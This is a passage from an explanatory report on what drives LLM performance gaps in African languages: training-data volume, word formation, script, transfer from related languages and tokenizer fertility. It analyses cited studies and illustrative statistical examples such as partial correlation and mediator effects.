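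Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low score to known faults in FLORES. They cite earlier work on those faults, so this explanation is better supported than the one for Amharic. But they did not correct the Yoruba sentences and rescore the models, so whether the faults lowered this score is still untested.

The AFRIDOC-MT results suggest that FLORES is at most part of the answer. AFRIDOC-MT is a separate dataset, and there too, GPT-4o scores lower when translating from English into Yoruba than into any of the other four languages. Yet when GPT-4o translates into English, it does better from Yoruba than from Hausa or Amharic. Yoruba also came fifth of 14 in the maths example, despite having only the ninth-largest amount of text. GPT models seem to understand Yoruba fairly well but have trouble writing it, at least in the form needed to score well.

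Google's translation model, trained on the public dataset MADLAD-400, shows the same pattern. The dataset has nearly equal amounts of Zulu and Yoruba text. Translating from English, the model scored 61.9 on chrF for Zulu and 20.8 for Yoruba. Translating into English, it scored 72.8 for Zulu and 60.6 for Yoruba. The amount of web text cannot explain these gaps, and neither can rich word formation, since Zulu has far more of it than Yoruba. However, the model also learned from translated sentence pairs, which may have been scarcer or worse for Yoruba.

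Yoruba's tone marks are a plausible cause, since missing or misplaced marks lower the score, as they did in Ghomálá'. Researchers could easily test this by removing the marks from both the model's translation and the human one, then scoring again. If the Yoruba score rose close to the Zulu score, the marks would be the model's main difficulty.

The direction of translation can also change the correlation between the amount of text and translation scores. Across these five languages, Spearman's coefficient between MADLAD-400 size and GPT-4o's BLEU score is 0.9 for translation from English and 0.2 for translation into it. Five languages are too few to establish either figure. But Azime and colleagues measured only translation into African languages, so their figure of 0.64 may be weak evidence of how the amount of text affects a model's understanding of those languages.

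### What these correlations leave out

Neither Ojo and colleagues nor Azime and colleagues measured linguistic complexity. They tested whether accuracy rises with the amount of text in a language, but not whether some languages are harder to learn. A strong correlation with text is compatible with complexity having no effect, a small effect, or even a large one if the languages with less text are also more complex.

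Squaring the coefficient of 0.85 gives 0.72, which means that the text ranks can account for 72% of the variation in the score ranks. This does not prove that data causes 72% of the differences between languages, because some of that 72% may come from other advantages that languages with more text have. The remaining 28% may come from grammatical complexity, but also from small test sets, poor translations or errors in the proxy.

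In the worked example, Swahili and Wolof are at opposite ends of both rankings, but Adelani's table lists both as agglutinative, so their broad type of word formation cannot explain the difference. Yoruba, which has few prefixes or suffixes, has about as much text as four Bantu languages of southern Africa: Xhosa, Shona, Zulu and Southern Sotho. If rich word formation made a language much harder, GPT-4 Turbo should have done clearly better in Yoruba. It scored 56.8% in Yoruba and averaged 54.1% in the other four, a difference well within the margin of error for 250 problems. This is weak evidence against a large effect of word formation, since it compares one language with four close relatives on a single test.

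## Separating data from the factors that travel with it

Swahili has more web text than any other language in AfroBench-Lite. It is also an official language in several countries, has settled spelling, and belongs to a family of several hundred related languages. A simple correlation between the amount of text and accuracy attributes the effects of all these advantages to text. The table lists the main confounds, which are factors that affect both the amount of text and accuracy.

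| Factor | How it goes with the amount of text | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language family | Bantu languages combine rich word formation with little text | Makes scarcity look like complexity, and complexity like scarcity |
| Likeness to English | European languages have the most text | Exaggerates the effect of data, and also of complexity, because English has few word forms |
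| Script | Latin-script languages have the most text worldwide, but Amharic has more than most African languages | Exaggerates the effect of data worldwide and hides it within Africa |
| Wealth and internet access | Richer speakers write more online | Exaggerates the effect of data if wealth also helps in other ways |
| Official status | Schools, courts and newspapers produce text | Exaggerates the effect of data, because standard spelling also helps |
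| Loanwords from English or French | Varies | Hides the effect of data if languages with little text borrow the most |
| Text in related languages | A language with little text may have a well-supplied relative | Usually hides the effect of data |

Wealth and official status need careful treatment because they also affect how much text exists. Alhanai and colleagues cite estimates that 66% of the world's poor live in Africa and that 66% of those people have no internet access. If poverty lowers accuracy only by reducing the amount of text, it doesn't bias the estimated effect of text, which is still the immediate cause. The estimate is biased if wealth also affects accuracy in another way, for example if companies find better translators for their tests in richer countries.

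Script may also be why leaving out Amharic made the correlation between text and maths scores stronger in the previous section.

Related languages matter because training on one language can improve a model's performance in another, an effect called transfer. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) added text in other languages to the training data of small models. Similarity in sentence structure between the added and target languages explained more of the models' performance than shared vocabulary or geographical distance did. Labelled data can also produce transfer. Alhanai and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B further on translated test questions, which improved its results by 5.6% on average in the same language and by 2.9% in others. Some of that gain may come from practice with the question format.

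### Holding data fixed

To find out whether complexity matters apart from data, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation. This measures how closely accuracy and complexity go together among languages with equal amounts of text. If A is accuracy, C is complexity and D is the (logarithmic) amount of data, then

r(AC, given D) = (r(AC) − r(AD) × r(CD)) / √((1 − r(AD)²)(1 − r(CD)²))

Suppose that data and accuracy correlate at 0.8, data and complexity at −0.6, and complexity and accuracy at −0.48. The last figure equals the product of the first two (0.8 × −0.6), so the correlation between complexity and accuracy is zero after controlling for data. In this invented example, complex languages do worse only because they have less text, although the −0.48 alone would suggest that complex grammar lowers accuracy.

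The calculation works only if the researcher knows the real amount of text. Usually there is just a proxy, such as the size of a public web collection. Suppose that its reliability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in the proxy reflects real differences between languages and the rest is random error. The error multiplies every correlation with data by √0.7, or 0.84. The correlation between data and accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the one between data and complexity goes from −0.6 to −0.50. The correlation between complexity and accuracy stays at −0.48, because neither involves the proxy. The partial correlation is now

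(−0.48 + 0.67 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ −0.22

Grammatical complexity appears to lower accuracy in this hypothetical case, even though it has no effect. This happens because, when two languages have the same measured amount of text, the more complex one tends to actually have less. The false effect is −0.09 when the measure of text has a reliability of 0.9, and −0.32 when the reliability is 0.5.

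Adding languages does not solve this problem. A partial correlation of −0.22 is far too small to be statistically significant with 14 languages but would be significant with about 80, so a larger study would make the false effect look more certain.

A better remedy is to estimate the proxy's reliability and correct for it. If two proxies are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals their reliability. Dividing 0.67 and −0.50 by √0.7 restores the original correlations, and the false effect disappears. But two collections from Common Crawl will share many errors, so comparing them will make the proxy look more reliable than it is. Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by testing models whose developers have published their training mixtures.

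When complexity has a real effect, errors in measuring it have the opposite result, making complexity look less important and data more so. If complexity and accuracy correlated at −0.66 instead of −0.48, their true partial correlation, controlling for data, would be about −0.38. A complexity measure with a reliability of 0.7 would weaken it to −0.29 and raise the partial correlation between data and accuracy from 0.67 to 0.73. A study is therefore likely to favour complexity if it measures grammar carefully but uses a crude proxy for data, and to favour data if it has exact data figures but rough grammatical labels. If complexity has no effect and the data figures are exact, errors in the complexity measure cannot make it appear to have one.

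### Entering several factors at once

Regression extends this method to many factors. Each coefficient estimates how much accuracy changes with one factor while the others in the equation stay the same.

In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) found that a language's resources predicted model accuracy better than its likeness to English did. They turned a database of grammatical features into multiple-choice questions, such as how large a language's set of consonants is, and put them to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. For 100 languages, 17 of them African, they used a random forest to predict whether a model's accuracy was high, middling or low. A random forest combines many decision trees and scores each factor by how much it helps the prediction. Unlike regression coefficients, these scores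 don't show whether a factor raises or lowers accuracy. For GPT-4o, the size of a language's Wikipedia scored 0.148, its resource class 0.125, its distance from English 0.105 and its family 0.019. These four factors ranked in the same order for the other two models.

The low score for family is partly a result of the sample. The 100 languages come from as many families as possible, so the program had few related languages from which to learn what a family has in common. The questions were also in English and tested facts about each language rather than the ability to use it. A model trained on an English grammar book about Zulu could correctly answer that Zulu has clicks and still be unable to read Zulu.

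Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested language use directly in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*. They had GPT-4 translate 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. As a proxy for GPT-4's training data, they used the number of words in each language in the older GPT-3's training data. An increase of one standard deviation in data was associated with a score 0.135 higher, and the same increase in distance from English with a score 0.067 lower.

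Data and distance also interacted, with a coefficient of 0.055. The loss from distance was therefore about 0.12 for languages with one standard deviation less data than average, but only 0.01 for those with one standard deviation more. This fits the learning curves in the first section, which suggest that a disadvantage matters most where text is scarce. But the evidence depends on the measure. When the team scored the same translations by matching words and phrases, the interaction was only 0.006, compared with a loss from distance of 0.048.

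Lin and colleagues also found differences between language families after adjusting for data. They don't say how many of their languages are African, but they label some "Niger-Congo" and others "Atlantic-Congo", which linguists usually treat as a branch of Niger-Congo. On word matching, the Niger-Congo group fell 0.14 below the Romance languages, while the Atlantic-Congo group fell 0.018 below. Such a large difference between related groups is hard to attribute to ancestry. Errors in the data proxy, or the particular languages in each group, are more likely causes.

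### When a control removes too much

In *DEPART*, the most elaborate of these analyses, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Five of the benchmarks are for Indian languages. They do not list the 63 languages, but their categories include the Ge'ez script and the Niger-Congo family, so at least two are African.

One unusual predictor is how similar a model's internal states are when it is given the same sentences in English and in another language. The table shows how many points of accuracy were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor.

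| Predictor | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states to English | +6.5 | +9.4 |
| Resource class | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Resource class, without internal similarity and fertility in the equation | +3.8 | +5.7 |
| Syntactic distance from English | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Fertility (tokens per word) | −2.1 | −5.1 |

Internal similarity was the only predictor whose effect was clearly different from zero in both kinds of task. But a model probably represents Swahili and English alike because it has read a lot of Swahili. Internal similarity would then be a mediator, a step between data and accuracy, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect of data. The result therefore doesn't show that data matters less than similarity. The resource coefficient fell by about 40% when the two extra predictors were added, and Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that resources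 and internal similarity overlap in the variation they explain. The same caution applies to tokenizers, which may be poor because text is scarce.

Resource class is also a crude proxy for the amount of data because it sorts languages into just five levels, while internal similarity is measured precisely on the model being tested. As in the invented example, some of the effect of data will tend to be attributed to similarity, because similarity is measured better.

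The effect of script can also be hard to isolate. If Amharic is the only language in the sample that uses Ge'ez, a regression cannot separate the effect of the script from the effects of Amharic's other features. Uppadhyay and colleagues had this problem with a set of text-generation tests, in which nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language, and they left those results out of their main analysis.

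### Evidence that data is not enough

The amount of text in a language does not alone decide how well a model understands it, since GPT-4o did better in Spanish and Catalan than in English, which has the most text. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension with 40 short scenarios about who did what to whom, which linguists translated into 11 languages besides English. GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 92% in Catalan, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 59% in Japanese. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the questions were about equally easy for them.

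The Catalan result is strong evidence against a pure data explanation, since the web has vastly more English than Catalan. But Catalan may benefit from transfer from Spanish, French and Italian, which all have plenty of text. If so, counting only Catalan text overstates how serious the shortage is.

The regression in the same study is less convincing. Its coefficients are in log-odds, so −0.60 means the odds of a correct answer fall by 45% for each standard deviation increase in the predictor.

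| Predictor | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Spanish | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| Distance from English | +0.10 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Number of speakers, Latin scripts | +0.05 | +0.08 | −0.25 |
| Additional effect of speakers, other scripts | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Moskvina and colleagues chose Spanish as a reference point because models did well in it. Languages close to the best performer will often do well too, so this choice partly explains the large coefficient for distance from Spanish. The equation also has six adjustable numbers for only 12 languages. Every coefficient looks precise because there are thousands of answers per language, but more answers in Greek provide no evidence about any other language. "Size" means the number of speakers, which is a poor proxy for the amount of text. Apart from English, Arabic is the only one of the 12 widely spoken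 in Africa, and none of the 12 originated south of the Sahara.

Script has a clearer effect when a model has to recall a fact. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked five models about local knowledge, such as facts about a Serbian monastery, in languages other than the one in which each fact is mainly recorded. One set of questions covered 12 languages and another covered 31, but the paper names no African language. With reading skill held constant, a model was more likely to answer correctly if the two languages shared a script, by 12.1 percentage points in the first set and 13.3 in the second. Whether the languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

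In a follow-up experiment, supplying the key name in its original language raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points for questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points for the others. Failure to match names across scripts is one cause of the gap, but it explains only a small part of it. If the result extends to African languages, an Amharic speaker who asks about something recorded mainly in English faces an obstacle that a Zulu speaker does not. The result does not show that script matters more than data, because the regression had already adjusted for reading skill, which depends on data.

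*Beyond Data Quantity* (Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel, 2024) has the best coverage of Africa among these analyses. It tests topic classification and translation into English for 204 languages, including the 57 African ones in FLORES-200. The models are old, but their developers disclosed the training data. The most useful predictors of performance were model size, the language's share of the training data, the overlap between its tokens and those of other languages, and whether it is spoken in the same countries as other languages. Physical distance between languages mattered less.

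Of the three models, Bloom was trained on 46 natural languages and XGLM on 30, so the recorded share of training data is zero for most of the 204 languages. Differences in performance among those languages must come from something else, and transfer from other languages is the obvious candidate. The effect of sharing a country is harder to interpret, because languages of the same country may borrow from each other, but their speakers also have similar levels of wealth and internet access.

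Accurate predictions don't rule out an important missing factor, although Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues argue that theirs are accurate enough to do so. If a missing factor closely tracked the included ones, the predictions would still be accurate even though the explanation was wrong. Word formation could be such a factor, and the researchers did not measure it.

### Comparing Bantu languages

None of these analyses directly measures how rich a language's word formation is. They compare data with similarity to English, which is a separate property. Turkish and Vietnamese are both unlike English, but only Turkish has long words made of many parts. Comparing languages within one family is a simple way to keep word formation roughly constant.

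Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Zulu and Luganda are all Bantu languages that build verbs from strings of prefixes and suffixes. Their scores in the maths example in the previous section still range from 77.6% in Swahili to 46.0% in Luganda, in the same order as their amounts of text. Rich word formation cannot explain this spread, because all four languages have it. Across all eight Bantu languages in the test, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the amount of text is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.99. It is still 0.90 without Swahili, and 0.89 without Lingala, whose text figure is doubtful.

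Unlike the other three languages, Swahili has no tone, and it has by far the widest official use. Comparing languages within the family therefore removes much of the variation in grammar, but not all of it, and none of the variation in wealth or status.

The eight Bantu languages can also serve as a yardstick for the rest. The line that best fits them is

score = 15.4 + 16.6 × log₁₀(megabytes of text)

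If rich word formation made a language much harder, languages without it should score well above this line.

| Language | Predicted from the Bantu line | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 62 | 64.4 | +3 |
| Yoruba | 55 | 56.8 | +2 |
| Oromo | 48 | 47.6 | 0 |
| Igbo | 55 | 48.4 | −7 |
| Wolof | 27 | 9.6 | −17 |
| Amharic | 60 | 40.4 | −20 |

Hausa and Yoruba, which have few prefixes or suffixes, are only 2 or 3 points above the line. The margin of error for 250 problems is about 6 points, so any penalty for Bantu word formation in this test was probably small. Amharic and Wolof are far below the line. Amharic uses a different script, and its score changed greatly with the prompt. Wolof has much less text than any of the Bantu languages, and the line may not hold for so little text.

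Zulu, Xhosa and Southern Sotho each have between 227 and 287 megabytes of text, but they differ in spelling. Zulu and Xhosa write a verb and its prefixes as one long word, while Southern Sotho writes many of the same parts separately. Alhanai and colleagues report that on Winogrande, the test of which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT-4o scored 68.3 in Zulu, 65.9 in Xhosa and 67.4 in Southern Sotho. Long written words do not seem to have put Zulu and Xhosa at a large disadvantage.

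### Zulu and Yoruba

Zulu and Yoruba have nearly the same amount of web text but form words very differently. In the previous section's results, maths scores in the two languages were too close to tell apart, and GPT-4o translated into English better from Zulu than from Yoruba. Neither result suggests that Zulu grammar is a serious obstacle.

But the two languages are equally supplied only if each has to rely on its own text. The other seven Bantu languages in the maths test have about 4,000 megabytes between them. Igbo, which belongs to the same branch as Yoruba, has 251. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a megabyte in a related language is worth a tenth of a megabyte in the language itself:

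- Zulu: 257 + 0.1 × 4,009 = 658 megabytes
- Yoruba: 239 + 0.1 × 251 = 264 megabytes

Zulu would then have 2.5 times as much useful text, which corresponds to a gain of 6 to 7 points on the Bantu line. If Zulu and Yoruba still scored the same, Zulu could be harder by about that amount, with transfer hiding the difference. The same reasoning applies to the yardstick above, because every Bantu language in it can benefit from the others.

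The tenth is a guess, and no figure here determines it. Yoruba may also have hidden disadvantages, such as inconsistent tone marks. The comparison can therefore rule out a very large penalty for rich word formation, but not one of several points. Training one model only on Zulu and another only on Yoruba would remove the help from related languages.

### Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin

Afrikaans, which developed from Dutch, is often the best-scoring African language. The table shows results from Alhanai and colleagues on the college medicine section of MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

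| Model | English | Afrikaans | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 84.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.9 | 68.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 | 56.1 | 32.9 |
| Aya 23 35B | 62.4 | 49.1 | 35.8 |

Aya 23 is the most informative of the four models. Cohere built it for 23 languages, including Dutch but neither Afrikaans nor Zulu, yet it scored 13 points higher in Afrikaans than in Zulu. Its training data may have included some Afrikaans, but the simplest explanation is that it could process Afrikaans partly as a variety of Dutch. Similarity to European languages seems to have made up for a lack of data in Afrikaans itself.

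GPT-4o's results in Afrikaans can't separate the effect of likeness to English from the effect of data, because developers commonly support Afrikaans and the model has probably read a good deal of it. Afrikaans also has simple word formation, with the same verb form for every person. Every explanation in this debate therefore predicts that the model will do well in Afrikaans, so the result doesn't help to choose between them. In a small sample, one such language can make data, likeness to English and simple grammar all look like stronger predictors than they are. Afrikaans also raises GPT-4o's mean Winogrande score for the 11 African languages, which is 64.8 with Afrikaans and 63.3 without it.

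Nigerian Pidgin would make a better test. It is a creole with mostly English vocabulary, but its sentences are built much like Yoruba's. "We will not see them" is one word in Swahili and five in Yoruba. Pidgin also uses five: *We no go see dem*, with separate words for "we", "not", the future, "see" and "them". Comparing Pidgin with Yoruba therefore varies the similarity to English while keeping word formation roughly the same. If a model did better in Pidgin without more training text, simple grammar could not explain the difference, and the likely reason would be the vocabulary Pidgin shares with English.

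Pidgin text is hard to count. A language identifier can easily mistake Pidgin for English, so a web collection may hold much more Pidgin than is labeled as such. That error would exaggerate how much Pidgin's similarity to English helps, because the model would seem to have learned Pidgin from almost no text. Pidgin is also at a disadvantage because it has no single standard spelling. A fair comparison would need test questions that Pidgin speakers wrote or translated and a hand-checked count of Pidgin text.

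## Checking the part played by tokenizers

Tokenizers usually split words in African languages into more pieces than English words. If this lowers accuracy, developers could close part of the gap without collecting new text.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close variant. The developer chooses a sample of text and a vocabulary size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. The program starts with only single characters or bytes as tokens. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

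Suppose the sample consists of three Swahili words: *tunaona* ("we see"), *tunasoma* ("we read") and *tutaona* ("we will see").

| Step | Most frequent pair | New token | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + a (4 times) | na | t-u-na-o-na, t-u-na-s-o-m-a, t-u-t-a-o-na |
| 2 | t + u (3 times) | tu | tu-na-o-na, tu-na-s-o-m-a, tu-t-a-o-na |
| 3 | tu + na (twice, a tie) | tuna | tuna-o-na, tuna-s-o-m-a, tu-t-a-o-na |
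| 4 | o + na (twice) | ona | tuna-ona, tuna-s-o-m-a, tu-t-a-ona |

The program found *tu-* ("we") but then merged it with *-na-*, which marks the present tense. In step 1 it also treated that *-na-* and the last two letters of *-ona* ("see") as the same unit, though they share only their spelling. This happens because BPE uses only frequency, not meaning.

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, and whatever it never learned to join stays in pieces. Three things raise fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

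- Little text. English dominates the samples, so the vocabularies consist largely of English words and word pieces, as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. If a sample had the same proportions as MADLAD-400, a Swahili word that makes up one in every 1,000 Swahili words would be only as frequent as an English word that makes up one in 3.75 million.
- Long words. The Swahili verb for "see" has several hundred forms, and few of them are frequent enough to become single tokens.
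- Non-Latin scripts. Many tokenizers start from bytes, and a Ge'ez character takes three. The program must spend merges on rebuilding characters before it can build words. Shani and colleagues add that a token may end in the middle of a character, and that unrelated characters may share a token because they share bytes.

### Some real splits

Kinyarwanda and Xhosa build verbs much as Swahili and Zulu do. The Kinyarwanda splits below come from *KinyaBERT* (Nzeyimana and Niyongabo Rubungo, 2022), and the Xhosa split comes from *Subword Segmental Language Modelling for Nguni Languages* (Meyer and Buys, 2022).

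| Word | English | Meaningful parts | BPE built on one language | Multilingual BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umwarimu (Kinyarwanda) | teacher | u-mu-arimu | umwarimu | um-wari-mu |
| twagezeyo (Kinyarwanda) | we arrived there | tu-a-ger-ye-yo | twag-ezeyo | twa-ge-ze-yo |
| sesihambe (Xhosa) | we are gone | se-si-hamb-e | sesi-ha-mbe | – |

The multilingual tokenizer splits the Kinyarwanda word for "teacher" into three tokens, while the one built only on Kinyarwanda keeps it whole. The difference comes from how much of each vocabulary is devoted to Kinyarwanda. In *Parallel Tokenizers*, Al Kautsar and Koto (2025) built an English vocabulary of only 30,522 tokens, yet it contains words as long as "administration".

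Neither tokenizer separates the parts of *twagezeyo*, and no split of the written word would reveal the stem *ger*, because the stem's last consonant changes before *-ye*. In a longer example from *KinyaColBERT* (2025), the tokenizer of Google's older model mBERT turns an eight-word Kinyarwanda question into 23 tokens, not counting the question mark.

### Fertility in 19 African languages

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenizers on the FLORES sentences in 19 African languages. The table shows some of the results in tokens per word.

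| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Southern Sotho | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Wolof | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Yoruba | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Zulu | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
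| Amharic | 11.9 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| N'Ko | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 |

N'Ko is a West African script for Mande languages such as Bambara. Nine of the 11 tokenizers split it into between 10.864 and 10.869 tokens per word. Such close agreement suggests that none of the nine learned any N'Ko sequences, so they fall back on single bytes.

Amharic fertility, the average number of tokens per word, fell by more than two thirds from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4. Fertility depends on how many tokens in the vocabulary are Amharic, so a large vocabulary alone is not enough to lower it. Cohere's Aya Expanse has about 255,000 tokens and still uses 9.8 per Amharic word, while Gemma 4 has 262,000 and uses 3.0. When Al Kautsar and Koto built a tokenizer on Amharic Wikipedia alone, it used only 1.66. Most of the Amharic penalty therefore comes from tokenizer design rather than the language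 itself.

The results include no African language in Arabic script. Somide planned to compare Hausa in Latin and Arabic script but found no parallel text. The paper's advice to developers still gives a ratio to English of about 8 for Arabic-script Hausa, which is not based on any measurement.

Somide divides each language's fertility (tokens per word) by that of English and treats the ratio as how many times more tokens the language needs to express the same meaning. This would be correct only if both languages used the same number of words to express it. The Kinyarwanda word *twagezeyo* takes four tokens, and its English translation, "we arrived there", takes at least three. Kinyarwanda looks as if it needs four times as many tokens when they are counted per word, but it needs at most a third more for the same content.

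Al Kautsar and Koto built one tokenizer for 13 languages and measured both quantities on the same FLORES sentences. The table gives both relative to Hausa.

| Language | Tokens per word | Tokens for the same sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| Oromo | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Amharic | 1.76 | 1.21 |

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, overstates how badly tokenizers handle languages with long words. Somide attributes the gap between Zulu and Southern Sotho to Zulu's denser word formation. But Zulu spelling joins many elements that Southern Sotho writes as separate words, so spacing probably explains much of the gap.

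### Fertility and accuracy in The Token Tax

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested whether models do worse in languages with higher fertility. They gave 11 models the AfriMMLU questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. OpenAI does not publish the tokenizer of one model, o1, so the analysis covers the other ten. For each model and subject, they fitted a line:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

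All 50 slopes (b) are negative, and 24 are significant at the 0.05 level. With 50 tests, a few would reach that level by chance, so the team applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. After it, 12 slopes were still significant. The steepest of the 50 is −0.185, for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, so accuracy there was 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. The flattest is −0.002, for DeepSeek R1 on global facts.

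The link is much weaker in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which had the highest average scores in the African languages among the ten models. One of GPT-4o's five slopes is significant before the correction, but none of the three models has a significant slope after it.

The fifty negative slopes are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same 16 languages. A language that models handle poorly will tend to have low scores in every subject and with every model. The closest fit in the study is for Aya 23 in elementary mathematics, where fertility accounts for 52% of the variation in accuracy. But Aya's average accuracy in that subject across the African languages was 25.8%, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

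English may have influenced the results too. The published statistics imply 17 data points per line, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English, which has low fertility and high accuracy, it would pull every slope down. Somide lists GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores for 14 African languages in Latin script, and those scores have a slightly positive correlation with fertility (0.16). Adding English, in which GPT-4o scored 88.6%, changes the correlation to −0.17.

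The two studies also disagree about fertility. Lundin and colleagues place Amharic below Swahili and Zulu, whereas Somide measured 11.9 tokens per Amharic word with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. At that fertility, the steepest line in *The Token Tax* would predict an accuracy of −125%. The teams may have counted Amharic words differently. Lundin and colleagues also report higher fertility for Swahili (2.8) than for Zulu (2.6), while Somide found Zulu higher with all 11 tokenizers.

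Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between relative fertility and GPT-4o's average score on three tests across 15 African languages. With so few languages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.54, so the result does not rule out a moderate link. Somide concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of accuracy, but the comparison cannot support that because it used the same tokenizer for every language.

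DeepSeek V3 and R1 share a tokenizer, so comparing them helps show whether accuracy can change while the tokenizer stays the same. Lundin and colleagues found that V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages, while R1, which reasons before answering, averaged 67.1%. In English the two were less than two points apart. High fertility (many tokens per word) therefore does not set a fixed limit on accuracy. However, the prompt told the models to give only the final answer, which put V3 at a disadvantage.

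Extra tokens reduce how much text fits in a context window (the amount a model can take in at once) and make training more expensive. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the window holds 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic, according to Somide. This matters for long documents but not for short exam questions. Lundin and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, but that is true only of the part of the computation that compares tokens with each other, and only if the sequences become twice as long. If developers keep the sequence length the same and process twice as many sequences, the cost roughly doubles.

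Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate fertility from data, because a language with little text tends to have high fertility as well.

### Why adjusting for fertility can mislead

Fertility is a mediator, like the internal similarity in the previous section, because data and complexity can affect accuracy through it. Putting all three in one regression to see which matters most would hold fertility fixed, which removes whatever part of the effect of data and complexity passes through the tokenizer.

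Suppose that ten times as much text raises accuracy by 10 points directly and also lowers fertility by 0.5, and that each extra token per word costs 8 points. The total effect of the text is

10 + (0.5 × 8) = 14 points

A regression that includes fertility would attribute only 10 points to the text. Now suppose that long words add one token per word and do no other harm. They would lower performance by 8 points in total, but the same regression would estimate the effect of complexity as zero. Speakers of the language would still lose those 8 points for as long as developers keep the tokenizer.

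A researcher who wants to know how much adding text would help should therefore leave fertility out of the regression. Including it makes sense when the question is whether the language would still be hard if the tokenizer split it no more finely than it splits English. Even then, the answer is reliable only if the regression also accounts for anything else that affects both fertility and accuracy, such as script.

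Adjusting for fertility (tokens per word) can make complex grammar look helpful. GPT-5's tokenizer uses almost the same number of tokens per word in Yoruba (2.26) as in Kinyarwanda (2.29), but Kinyarwanda has far richer word formation and about three times as much web text. If a study compares languages of equal fertility without a good measure of data, the benefit of Kinyarwanda's extra text may look like a benefit of its grammar.

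### Changing the tokenizer and keeping the text

Experiments avoid these problems by training models on the same text with different tokenizers. Nzeyimana and Niyongabo Rubungo did this with 2.4 gigabytes of Kinyarwanda, about 390 million words. They trained each model to fill in missing words, then trained it on a specific task. One model received BPE tokens, and a second received the meaningful parts of each word in a single sequence. The third, KinyaBERT, combined the parts of each word before processing the sentence. They also trained a version of KinyaBERT on word stems alone, without prefixes or suffixes. The name-finding scores below are F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

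| Input | Finding names | Sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE tokens | 74.8 | 79.1 | 88.3 |
| Meaningful parts in one sequence | 72.8 | 80.7 | 86.9 |
| KinyaBERT | 77.2 | 80.9 | 88.0 |
| Stems only | 76.4 | 77.5 | 88.4 |

Splitting words correctly helped only on sentiment, the one task where the second model beat BPE. KinyaBERT did better on names and sentiment, but the experiment controlled only for the text, not for linguistic knowledge. KinyaBERT also relied on part-of-speech labels and a word-analysis program with many handwritten rules, which native speakers had developed.

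The stems-only version still beat BPE at finding names, so much of the gain on that task seems to come from recognising different forms as the same word. Leaving out the affixes hurt sentiment analysis more, possibly because a Kinyarwanda prefix can mean "not".

Meyer and Buys did not need such a program. Their model learns where to split words while it learns to predict text, by adding up the probabilities of all possible splits. They tested it on South Africa's four Nguni languages, which include Zulu. The scores are in bits per character, the average information needed to predict each character. Lower is better, and scores can be compared across tokenizers because the number of characters stays the same. The models in the first two rows use the same older type of neural network.

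| Units | Xhosa | Zulu | South Ndebele | Swati | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| BPE tokens | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
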